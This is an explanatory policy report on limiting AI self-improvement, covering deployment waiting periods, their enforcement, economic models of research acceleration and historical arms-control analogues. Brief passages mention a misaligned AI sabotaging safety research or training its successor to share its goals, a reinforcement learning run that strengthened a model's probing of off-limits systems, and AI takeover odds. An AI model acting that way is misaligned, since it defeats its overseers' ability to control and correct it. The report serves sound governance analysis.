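Anna Wang proposes a waiting period with a more precise starting point in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026). During training, developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints. Under Wang's rule, a developer could use a checkpoint internally only for safety testing until a fixed number of days after filing its hash with an auditor. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and with a good formula, nobody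 knows a practical way to produce a second file with the same hash. The auditor can therefore confirm later which model the developer filed without ever holding the weights.

The rule would cover a whole family of models as soon as one of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Models below a minimum level of capability would be exempt. A developer that claimed an exemption and later found that the claim was wrong would pay a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named checkpoint to deal with a specific incident, such as a harmful model that a newly repaired model could counter.

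Developers could keep training a model during its wait. Wang considered forbidding this too, but thought developers would then save fewer checkpoints for testing. A halt in training could also create an overhang, a stock of unused ideas that allows a jump in capability when the limit ends.

Under Wang's rule, each checkpoint has its own ten-day waiting period, so a developer could file one every day and, after the first ten days, have a new ten-day-old checkpoint to use each day. The result is a constant lag, whereas Anthropic's rule produces a gap after each model. Anthropic's 14 days also begin "after training", which is hard to date when post-training can go on for months. Read literally, the commitment does not stop researchers from using an unfinished checkpoint before the 14 days begin.

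Other proposals tie the wait to a model's age or release. Wang notes that the AI Futures Project has suggested allowing only AI systems trained at least nine months earlier to assist AI research. Brinton would let laboratories use only publicly released models for internal research. Brinton calculates that Anthropic's internal models were on average about five points ahead of its public ones on the capability index in METR's report between late February and late September 2026. Brinton's rule would remove the research advantage of keeping a model secret, but it would also give companies a reason to release models early. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve. Brinton's rule would make that pause harder to keep, because the pause would also hold up Anthropic's research.

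### Hard cases

The table applies the wording of these proposals to five uses of AI. "Wait" means the waiting period in the rule concerned.

| Use of AI | 2024 red line | Khanna's bill | Amodei's proposed law | Anthropic's 14 days | Wang's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model writes training code that engineers review | Allowed | Depends on the definition of RSI | Forbidden during wait | Forbidden during wait | Forbidden during wait |
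| New model generates training data for a successor | Allowed with approval | Depends on the definition | Forbidden during wait | Forbidden during wait | Forbidden during wait |
| New model designs experiments that a person approves without reading | Depends on what counts as approval | Depends on the definition | Forbidden during wait | Forbidden during wait | Forbidden during wait |
| New model does safety research that also raises capability | Allowed with approval | Depends on the definition | Forbidden during wait, unless the law makes an exception | Allowed | Forbidden during wait |
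| Older model builds its successor without people | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The safeguards that Clymer and colleagues propose would apply in all five cases once automation became significant. The monitoring bill would not forbid any of the five.

None of the waiting periods forbids full RSI. Once a model had completed its wait, a developer could let it build a successor with nobody involved, which is what Amodei calls dangerous. The successor would also have to wait, so the loop would run more slowly but still without people. Another part of Amodei's proposed law might prevent this, because it would let government or licensed testers block internal training.

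Code is hard to classify by purpose. Code that runs a model faster makes answers cheaper for customers, but it also lets the developer run more research agents for the same money. Requiring human approval would not necessarily slow this work down. Anthropic gives each new model the code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. A person sets the goal and fixed checks test the result, so such work would satisfy the 2024 red line. Real training code probably leaves less room for improvement than the code in this test, but any gain would let a developer train a better model on the same chips.

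**Training data.** In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own successful attempts, so it literally generates its own training data. A law that treated this as self-improvement would forbid post-training as developers now practise it. Wang's rule avoids this problem by not counting further training of a checkpoint's own weights as use. But it would forbid a checkpoint from writing exercises or grading answers for a different model until the waiting period ended.

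Whether a ban applies can also depend on the successor's size. Developers often use a large model to train a smaller, cheaper one. Amodei's law would probably permit this, because the smaller model is not a frontier model. The 2024 red line would require approval if the new model had similar abilities to the old one.

These restrictions also leave a gap if a developer releases a model before its wait ends. Anthropic's commitment covers its own research and Wang's rule covers internal use, so neither would stop another AI company from using the released model to improve its own models. The developer might also train a later model on its customers' conversations.

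If agents propose 1,000 experiments a day and one person reviews them in eight hours, each proposal gets 29 seconds, and approval becomes a formality. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. It already has an automated Claude reviewer check proposed changes to its code. When Anthropic ran this reviewer on past changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. The tool is useful alongside human review but a poor substitute for it, and a rule requiring human approval would be meaningless if the person simply accepted the AI reviewer's verdict.

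A rule could require the person who approves an experiment to explain what it tests and what could go wrong, as well as sign off on it. This is close to the understanding that Clymer and colleagues recommend. It would limit automated research to the speed at which people can follow it. Developers would lose much of the speed they now gain from AI, so they would have a strong incentive to accept very thin explanations.

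The case for exempting safety research is that people most need to understand the newest model's behaviour, and that model may also be the best tool for studying it and for finding security flaws. Without an exemption, a waiting period would delay the safety work it is meant to allow time for.

Safety research can also raise capability, which complicates a ban. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents running Claude studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. The result did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells.

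This was safety research, because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. But it measured success by the strong model's performance, so a method that worked on large models would also get more capability out of them. Anthropic's 14-day rule would permit such a project because of its aim. Wang's rule would not, because it exempts only testing of the new model, not research by it. The wording of Amodei's proposed law would also rule out the project if its results enhanced a later frontier model.

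The exemption in Anthropic's rule could therefore become large. The company has moved dozens of technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others. This is evidence that it takes safety work seriously, but it also means that many people on safety teams know how to make models more capable, so a team's name is a poor guide to the effect of its research. A narrower exemption could list permitted projects in advance and keep their results out of the training of new models until the wait is over, although researchers would still remember what they had learned.

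### What an inspector would have to see

To enforce any waiting period, an inspector needs to know which model is running and when its wait began. Wang's filed hash makes this fairly easy for models the developer has declared. The inspector can compute the hash of the weights in use and compare it with the one on file. An undeclared model is harder to find, because the inspector would need to see what runs on all of the company's large computing clusters. Developers also often compress a model to make it run faster, which changes the hash. The rule would have to state whether a compressed or slightly retrained copy needs a new filing.

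The inspector must also be able to tell whether the rule applies to a model. Amodei's rule applies to models that are significantly more capable, and Wang's trigger is similar. Both require tests before internal use begins, and a developer that tests with weak tools or little inference compute may underestimate its model's capability. Wang's penalty for a mistaken exemption gives developers a reason to test properly, but it is imposed only after the model has helped with research.

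Purpose is much harder to check than identity. To enforce Anthropic's rule, someone would have to read what researchers asked the new model to do and decide whether they were trying to raise capability. Routine inspection of a frontier developer would involve far more material than the Hugging Face transcripts, which were too long for METR's researchers to read themselves. The developer's staff could also describe a capability project as safety work.

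Wang's rule is easier to enforce than the other, because any internal use outside safety testing is a violation, whatever its purpose. But it also forbids more harmless and useful work. For example, Anthropic's models did much of the work of finding the 18,000 security problems in the company's systems, and under Wang's rule its newest model could not have joined such a search until its waiting period ended.

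Enforcing an approval rule requires evidence that reviewers understood the experiments they approved, but a log can record only who approved an experiment and how long they had it open. An inspector could question reviewers about a random sample of their decisions, or insert deliberately flawed proposals and count how many they reject. Khanna's plan to place independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory would make such tests possible, though his bill would first have to define what counts as approval.

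A developer could pass all these inspections and still make up for part of a wait. It could give its previous model more inference compute, run more copies of it in parallel, or have staff prepare experiments for when the new model becomes available. The wait has little effect if the two models are close in capability, and more if the new model is a large advance, because the older one is then a poor replacement.

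## How much time would limits on self-improvement gain?

A limit on self-improvement gains time only if AI is speeding up research and developers can't get the same speedup another way. Economic models of research help estimate how much of a speedup the limit could prevent.

### How research feeds on itself

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, adapt a standard equation for technological progress. In it, *S* is the level of AI software, which covers algorithms, data, post-training and everything else that improves AI apart from more computing power. *L* is research labour and *C* is the compute available for experiments. Labour and compute combine into research effort, *R*:

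*R* = *L*^α × *C*^(1−α)

Software then grows at the proportional rate

*g* = *a* × *R*^λ / *S*^β

The exponent α measures how much research depends on labour rather than compute. λ is below 1 because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. β is above 0 because improvements get harder to find as software gets better. The constant *a* is set so that the equation matches observed growth.

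While people do the research, *L* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, better software means more or better AI researchers on the same chips, so *L* rises in proportion to *S*. With *C* fixed, software's growth rate is then proportional to *S*^(λα−β). Davidson and Houlden call λα/β the returns to software research, or *r*. Each doubling of software takes less time than the last only if *r* is above 1. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer and the growth rate falls toward zero.

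Their median estimate of *r* is 1.2. With their central values for the other exponents, each doubling would take about 3% less time than the one before, so progress would barely accelerate. But their range for *r* runs from 0.4, at which each doubling would take 37% longer than the one before, to 3.6, at which each would take 14% less time.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found that training efficiency in computer vision doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research input. Davidson and Houlden start their estimate from this figure and raise it to 4, because better software also makes models more capable and post-training adds further gains. They then lower it to 1.2, because in their scenario the supply of chips stops growing and good ideas become scarcer. Several of these steps are informed guesses, and a modest change in any of them could move *r* below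 1.

At first, *r* matters less than how fast the loop starts. Davidson and Houlden define full automation as replacing each researcher with 30 AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They estimate that software would then improve about 8 times as fast as it did from 2020 to 2024, with a range of 2 to 32. They take the recent doubling time to be three months, so the first doubling would take about 11 days. Even if *r* were 0.4, which means the loop would eventually die out, the first five doublings would take about four months, compared with 15 months at the earlier rate.

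In their simulations, software improvements alone have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it assumes that nobody pauses to understand or check what the AI systems are doing.

### Does scarce compute hold the loop back?

A thousand AI researchers are of little use if they must all wait for the same chips to test their ideas. How much a shortage of chips slows research depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. At an elasticity of zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers. The table shows what happens to research effort if labour rises 900-fold (30 × 30), compute stays the same and the two have equal weight.

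| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort rises by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 2 | 240 |
| 1, as Davidson and Houlden assume | 30 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 (no gain) |

At an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of extra labour could do more than double research effort.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Wu, offers a first estimate of the elasticity at frontier developers, in two versions with opposite results. In the baseline version, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so the loop could accelerate without more chips. The other version accounts for frontier experiments needing more compute as models grow, and finds an elasticity close to zero. The data on research compute and wages are too thin to show which version is right.

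The main question is whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If methods that work on small models often fail on large ones, researchers must test them at full size, and fixed compute allows only a few such tests. Davidson and Houlden reply that developers could run only a few full-size tests even when software was improving quickly. Developers had more chips each year, but frontier models also needed more, so the number of these tests did not rise.

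Measurements from 2026 rule out only the extreme case, in which compute is the scarce input, the elasticity is zero and AI labour adds nothing. METR's November estimate for Anthropic was a near doubling of the pace of progress, though METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. An elasticity of 0.5 would allow a gain of 1.7 and then almost no more, so the measurement doesn't show whether the self-improvement loop is about to stall or run away.

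Other inputs can also run short. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, data, and the compute needed to train models and to run AI systems that do research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates advances that let the same chips do more AI research from advances that reduce the share of tasks only people can do. The first kind can't sustain an intelligence explosion alone, because research needs all its tasks done and the tasks left to people would hold up the rest.

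This dispute affects which limit is worth having. A ban on using AI systems as researchers would slow progress a great deal if labour is the scarce input, but if compute is scarce, the ban would have little effect and a limit on chips would do more. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models a case in which compute for experiments drives all algorithmic progress. In that case, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. The result assumes that no runaway loop occurs.

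### A 60-day wait in numbers

An example with invented numbers helps explain why a waiting period causes a delay different from its own length. Suppose each new model takes 240 days of research at the initial speed and doubles the speed of research as soon as developers are allowed to use it. Without a limit, the first model takes 240 days, the second 120 and the third 60.

With a 60-day wait, the first model is still ready on day 240, but researchers must keep using their old tools until day 300. By then they have completed 60 of the 240 days' work that the second model needs. They do the remaining 180 days' work at double speed, in 90 days, so the second model is ready on day 390 instead of day 360.

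| Model | Ready without a wait | Ready with a 60-day wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | day 240 | day 240 | 0 days |
| Second | day 360 | day 390 | 30 days |
| Third | day 420 | day 480 | 60 days |
| Fourth | day 450 | day 540 | 90 days |
| Fifth | day 465 | day 570 | 105 days |

Each of the first three waits delays progress by 30 days, because 60 days of research at half speed achieve as much as 30 at full speed. These delays add up, so the total soon exceeds 60 days. If research stopped completely during each wait, the fifth model would be 240 days late.

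The wait causes less delay when each model is a smaller advance. If each model made research only 25% faster, a 60-day wait would add 12 days per generation, because the older model would be nearly as good. If each model doubled research speed, as in the original example, a 14-day wait would delay the fifth model by 28 days.

The wait also does not stop the acceleration in this example. Each model must sit unused for 60 days, but several can wait at once. On day 570, both the fourth and fifth models are waiting, and each will speed up research when its 60 days end.

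### Estimates for Amodei's proposal

Gould and Bostock tested the waiting period in the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, a simulation of how progress accelerates as AI takes over AI research. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost all intellectual work) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. As in the example, the AI model already in use is only slightly behind the new one.

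Lifland gives the project's own estimates for two earlier milestones. The table combines them with Gould and Bostock's figures for superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months | – |

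Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. For the longer wait, Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's rule would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a developer could use small improvements immediately, which would shorten the delay. The two sets of estimates agree well, but they come from the same simulation, so neither confirms the other.

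That simulation recently underestimated how much AI would speed up progress. In August, its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts and now think that full automation of AI research will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They investigated why their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

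The forecasters had already changed how they predict the automation of coding. Their original method extrapolated the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, but nobody knows what length would amount to replacing programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), they preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work. This is closer to what they want to predict, but it depends on knowing the speedup accurately.

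ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, a post on the forum LessWrong, changes one assumption and gets a very different date. The post divides research judgement into two skills. One is predicting whether a result from a small experiment will hold at large scale, which developers can check and so train for. The other is telling whether a better score reflects anything of real value, which is much harder to check. If AI improves at the second skill one-sixth as fast as the AI Futures Project assumes, the automation of nearly all white-collar work moves from June 2027 to February 2029. That shift of 20 months is far larger than any delay in the table.

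Slower progress would also make a waiting period less effective, because the older model would be a better substitute for the new one. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project considers this an advantage, because such a rule has its largest effect when AI is improving fastest and the danger is greatest. People who doubt that self-improvement will run away can accept the rule because they would expect it to slow development only slightly.

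Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. A delay of 126 days is about a third of a year, and Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not gain the time he wants. However, the waiting period is only one part of the legislation he outlines, and an agency could lengthen it. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of waiting gains about 2.6 days with a 14-day wait, but only about 2.1 with a 60-day wait. At the lower rate, gaining a year would take a wait of about six months, and probably longer because the rate would probably keep falling.

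Anthropic's six-week delay to its next pretraining run gains much less time. In Lifland's modelling, it postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. When the run begins, the company can use whatever it learned during the delay.

### What would continue under a complete ban?

A law could go further than a waiting period and forbid all use of AI in AI research. In the worked example, each model would then take 240 days. The fifth would arrive on day 1,200, two years later than without a limit. But other things besides AI labour make research faster, and the example leaves them out.

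METR's estimate gives a rough idea of what a ban on using AI in AI research would do in late 2026. If AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast, the ban would stretch a year of progress to about 20 months. Anthropic would still advance about 1.2 times as fast as its historical rate. If AI later made progress eight times as fast, a year of progress would take eight years under the ban. Most of the time a ban could gain therefore depends on future acceleration, which is the part forecasters are least able to predict.

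Developers could meanwhile keep building larger models. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent AI progress came from using more compute, and a ban on using AI systems as researchers would not affect that half. In ronbodkin's simulation, the compute supply grows by about 180% a year, nearly tripling annually, over the next two years. A ban would also free the chips that had been running AI researchers, and developers could use them for experiments, training or serving customers.

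Developers could also do more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one scale. That score began growing 90% faster in April 2024, at about the time developers began to focus on reinforcement learning and on models that reason before they answer. The timing does not prove that these methods caused the change. But AI did little more for researchers at that time than supply short pieces of code, so people can nearly double the pace of progress without AI-led research.

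A ban that covered only research would not stop developers from using more inference compute or larger groups of agents, like the one that attacked Hugging Face. Human researchers would also keep looking for better algorithms, starting from whatever AI had discovered before the ban.

Some of these substitutes could be riskier than what the ban removes. OpenAI found that one of its reinforcement learning runs had strengthened a model's attempts to probe off-limits systems. A developer that replaced AI systems doing research with much more reinforcement learning might get equally capable models and understand them no better.

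### When does a ban lower risk?

A ban gains the most time if AI labour is an important source of progress and other inputs can't easily replace it. Experts disagree about whether this will be true. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, records disagreement about how likely a dramatic acceleration is, but concludes that the possibility justifies preparing now.

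A ban can also lower risk without gaining any time. A misaligned AI system that does research could sabotage safety work or train its successor to share its own goals. The AI Futures Project lists delaying this danger as one benefit of keeping the newest models out of research. If people design the next model instead, and really do the work and understand it, that model might be just as capable, but no earlier model would have had the chance to shape it.

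The time gained by limiting self-improvement helps only if someone uses it. If a ban slowed safety research as much as other AI research, governments would have more months to prepare, but no more safety research would have been done by the time each new model arrived.

The time gained also depends on enforcement, because a developer could obey the ban on the chips that auditors watch and break it on others. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even a rule that isn't about compute, such as a delay to internal deployment, therefore requires an audited account of how a company uses its chips.

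The ban must also cover the developers that could take the lead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful developer has an 80% chance of being first to build a very powerful AI, with a 10% risk of disaster if it is. A careless rival has the other 20%, with a 30% risk, so the total risk is 14%. If a ban that binds only the careful developer halves that developer's risk to 5% but raises the rival's chance of being first to 60%, the total risk rises to 20%. In this example, the ban reduces the total risk only if the rival's chance of being first stays below 36%.

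Whether a ban in the United States would give China the lead depends on how far behind Chinese companies are. The AI Futures Project estimates that they are four to eight months behind. It thinks they would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because they learn a lot from American models and algorithms. On this estimate, the United States could slow down alone for about a year before it faced the trade-off in the example.

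In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) is more optimistic because the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI improves, that compute can run more AI researchers and experiments, and more AI workers in the rest of the economy. Parrack takes seriously the possibility that China pools its chips while American companies compete, that export controls fail, or that the United States loses its lead by accident.

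The compute advantage supports a temporary slowdown better than a lasting ban on AI-led research. While it lasted, a ban would stop American companies from using their extra chips to run AI researchers, which is one of the main ways Parrack expects the advantage to help. The United States could recover its lead quickly only if the government could lift the ban quickly.

### Plans for a longer delay

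The AI Futures Project wants to gain more time by restricting several routes at once. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of compute that a company may use to make AI more capable. The cap would cover experiments, data generation, training and the AI agents that help with them. In their illustration, a company uses 64% of its compute for these purposes. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

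This gain is about three times what Gould and Bostock find for a 60-day wait, although the two estimates use different milestones. The cap gains more time because it leaves fewer substitutes. A company can't make up for fewer AI researchers with a larger training run if both count towards the same 15%. People could still find more efficient algorithms, and auditors would have to decide which work improves capability. Larsen and Dean think even a year would probably be too little to prevent AI systems from taking over, and want governments to use the time to set up a more durable arrangement.

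*How to pace the US frontier* set out several options in August. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. A less drastic option would require companies to use, for example, 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish. Publication makes it pointless to pass off capability research as safety research, because competitors would get the results too.

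Another option is the AI Futures Project's nine-month version of the waiting period, which allows faster progress than the compute shares while AI is weaker and slows it more once AI is stronger. The group would prefer most of the delay to come late, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can contribute more to safety research. It recommends either the compute shares or the nine-month rule. Its ideal is a limit on the risk itself, but this would take longer to prepare and would depend on the judgement of independent assessors.

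If the United States acts alone and wants to stay ahead of China, it can slow down only so far under any of these options. To illustrate its preferred regime, the AI Futures Project supposes a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover if development continues at full speed, and about 40% if the United States slows down as much as it can while keeping its lead. The figures are only examples, but they show why the group considers domestic limits insufficient.

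In AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, which the group presents as a recommendation and not a prediction, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Larsen, one of its writers, wants the transition to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look*. In the scenario, companies in several countries advance slowly and reveal everything except their models' weights, so that outsiders can check their work.

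The ten years are part of the scenario, so they are not comparable with the 126 days that Gould and Bostock calculated. They also depend on a verified agreement that slows AI development as a whole. Amodei also wants coordination with China, but he considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland replies that making the risks that small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead allows.

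A longer delay also creates a larger overhang. If an international agreement kept chips out of AI development for years and then collapsed, the countries involved could use them all at once and produce the fast takeoff they had tried to avoid. *AI 2040* proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to keep those chips from being used in a new race.

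## What happened when other technologies were limited by technique?

Governments and scientists have restricted particular kinds of warship, bomb test, missile and experiment, and in several cases there are good figures for what followed. These records are useful because forecasts of how AI developers would respond to a limit rest on models and guesses.

### Battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships at great expense. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. The treaty capped each country's total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) at 525,000 tons for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 for France and Italy. It also limited each new capital ship to 35,000 tons (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922, in *Foreign Relations of the United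 States*). The five countries had to scrap more than 1.6 million tons of ships, according to Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922*.

Under a looser rule for cruisers, none could exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns above 8 inches, but a country could build as many as it liked. Britain believed it needed 70 to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan wanted, and the dispute became so heated that negotiators gave up on limiting numbers, as the history blog Naval Gazing (2018) recounts. Navies then built cruisers to the size and gun limits, and the "treaty cruiser" became a standard design. Aircraft carriers of 10,000 tons or less were also exempt from the tonnage caps, and Japan designed the *Ryūjō* to use this exemption. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, signed in London in 1930, extended limits to small carriers and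 capped heavy cruisers at 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan.

The 1922 treaty also let each country convert two capital ships due to be scrapped into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The United States and Japan both did so, and Japan's two, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

The battleship race stopped for more than a decade. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted a smaller fleet because the Americans would have to reduce theirs too, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Later Japanese leaders thought this a bad bargain. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would withdraw, the limits lapsed two years later, and Japan built the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons. It is hard to say how much the treaty contributed to the move to cruisers and carriers,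 because navies were already experimenting with carriers in 1921. But the treaty left them with money, shipyards and half-built hulls that they could no longer use for battleships.

### Nuclear tests

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They could still test underground if no radioactive debris left their territory, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. The table totals the three countries' tests, using yearly figures from the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*, and excludes the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

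| Tests by the three countries | 1945–1963 | 1964–1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Atmosphere, space or under water | 455 | 0 |
| Underground | 136 | 1,199 |
| Average per year, all types | 31 | 41 |

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain kept to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which allowed only underground nuclear tests. They tested more often than before, although never again as often as in 1962, when they carried out 177 tests. France and China did not sign, and conducted another 69 atmospheric tests, the last in 1980.

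Whether the ban worked depends on which danger it was meant to reduce. The UN's scientific committee on radiation estimates in *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* that the average person's annual dose from atmospheric tests peaked at 0.11 millisieverts in 1963 and was below 0.006 in the 1990s, a fall of about 95%. Underground tests sometimes leaked radioactive gas across borders, and according to the National Security Archive (2013), the two superpowers tacitly agreed to keep these leaks quiet. But a fully contained underground explosion releases very little radioactive gas, so moving tests underground made them much safer for the public.

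The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty still allowed underground testing, which was also good enough for weapons designers. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, countries carried out the overwhelming majority of all nuclear tests to develop weapons or study their effects. They continued to improve their warheads after the ban, and it did little to slow the arms race.

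An earlier pause ended worse. The three countries stopped all testing in November 1958, without a treaty. When the pause collapsed in September 1961, the Soviet Union carried out 59 tests in four months, compared with 34 in its busiest previous year. One had a yield of 50 megatons, the largest man-made explosion ever. This looks like an overhang, since designers had kept working while they could not test, though a crisis over Berlin that summer also gave Soviet leaders a political motive.

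### Missiles with several warheads

The SALT I agreement of May 1972 froze the number of American and Soviet launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The United States could keep 1,054 on land and 656 on submarines, and the Soviet Union could keep about 1,600 on land and 740 on submarines. The agreement did not limit bombers or the number of warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. By then the United States could put several warheads on one missile and send each to a different target, using a technology called MIRV.

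Gerard Smith, the head of the US arms control agency, warned in 1969 that an agreement that left some weapons unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels", a phrase Kieninger (2016) used in the title *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*. According to US Defense Department figures, American strategic warheads rose from 5,700 in mid-1972 to 9,000 at the start of 1981, and Soviet ones from 2,500 to 7,000. Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, estimate that the Soviet Union had 2,550 warheads in 1972 and 9,997 in 1985.

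The extra warheads also made a crisis more dangerous. Suppose each side has 100 missiles with one warhead apiece. An attacker must use up at least one missile for every missile it destroys, so it gains nothing by striking first. If each missile instead carries ten very accurate warheads, an attacker can aim two warheads at each of the enemy's 100 missiles using only 20 of its own. Each side then has a reason to fire first. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, argues that American fears of such a Soviet strike were unfounded.

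A ban on MIRVs was possible for a short time. Kieninger reports that the State Department, the arms control agency and several White House science advisers thought US intelligence could monitor one without on-site inspections. In April 1970, the United States proposed banning testing and deployment, but not production, and demanded on-site inspections. The Soviet Union offered to ban production and deployment, but not testing, without inspections. Kieninger argues that Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, designed the American offer so that the Soviet Union would refuse it. The United States completed its MIRV tests that summer, after which a testing ban would have locked in its lead. The lead did not last, because the Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in 1974.

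Kieninger concludes that SALT I spurred the arms race, but Kissinger disagreed. In Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*, he points out that the Pentagon had chosen the agreed American totals before arms control was under discussion. In Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, he blames later growth on the failure to conclude the next agreement. In 1974 he had said he wished he had thought harder about "a MIRVed world". Arms Control Wonk (2016) calls such regrets less than candid, arguing that everyone involved knew what would follow.

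Kissinger is right that the treaty did not create MIRVs, since the United States was already testing them in 1968. But the treaty restricted something neither side badly needed more of. Kieninger adds that it pushed the Nixon administration to spend more on strategic weapons.

### Recombinant DNA

The best-known case of researchers limiting their own work began in July 1974, when a group of American biologists published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to hold off on certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread among people.

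In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with graded precautions. The riskier an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be. For many experiments researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The scientists at Asilomar agreed to put off a few of the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into rules for the scientists it funded, and it began to relax them within a few years.

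The policy was meant to move researchers to safer methods. Few had much reason to evade the rules, because they could soon do most of what they wanted with those methods. A biologist who moved an experiment into weakened bacteria, for example, still got the result with less danger.

No known outbreak has come from recombinant DNA research, but this is weak evidence that the rules worked, because the original danger was probably small. Historians disagree about why the rules were loosened. The usual account is that experience showed the early fears to be exaggerated, but Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that commercial interest and fear of foreign competition were major reasons. If she is right, commercial interest helped weaken even a limit that practitioners had asked for.

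### Gain-of-function experiments

In gain-of-function research, scientists give a virus new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily, to learn how it might cause a pandemic. In October 2014, after a series of safety lapses in federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to enhance influenza, SARS or MERS viruses in this way, according to the NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*.

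The pause affected 21 projects already under way, and 10 of them later received exceptions, according to Francis Collins, then the NIH's director, as quoted in Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. In two cases researchers kept their grants and spent the money on other work, according to *Research Reviews*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office.

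The definition was also open to interpretation. In 2016 NIH staff flagged a proposal from EcoHealth Alliance, a research organisation working with a laboratory in Wuhan, to build hybrid bat coronaviruses. NIH reviewers decided that the pause did not cover it, according to emails obtained by U.S. Right to Know, a group that campaigns against such research. Whether the pause applied depended heavily on predicting what an experiment would produce before anyone had done it.

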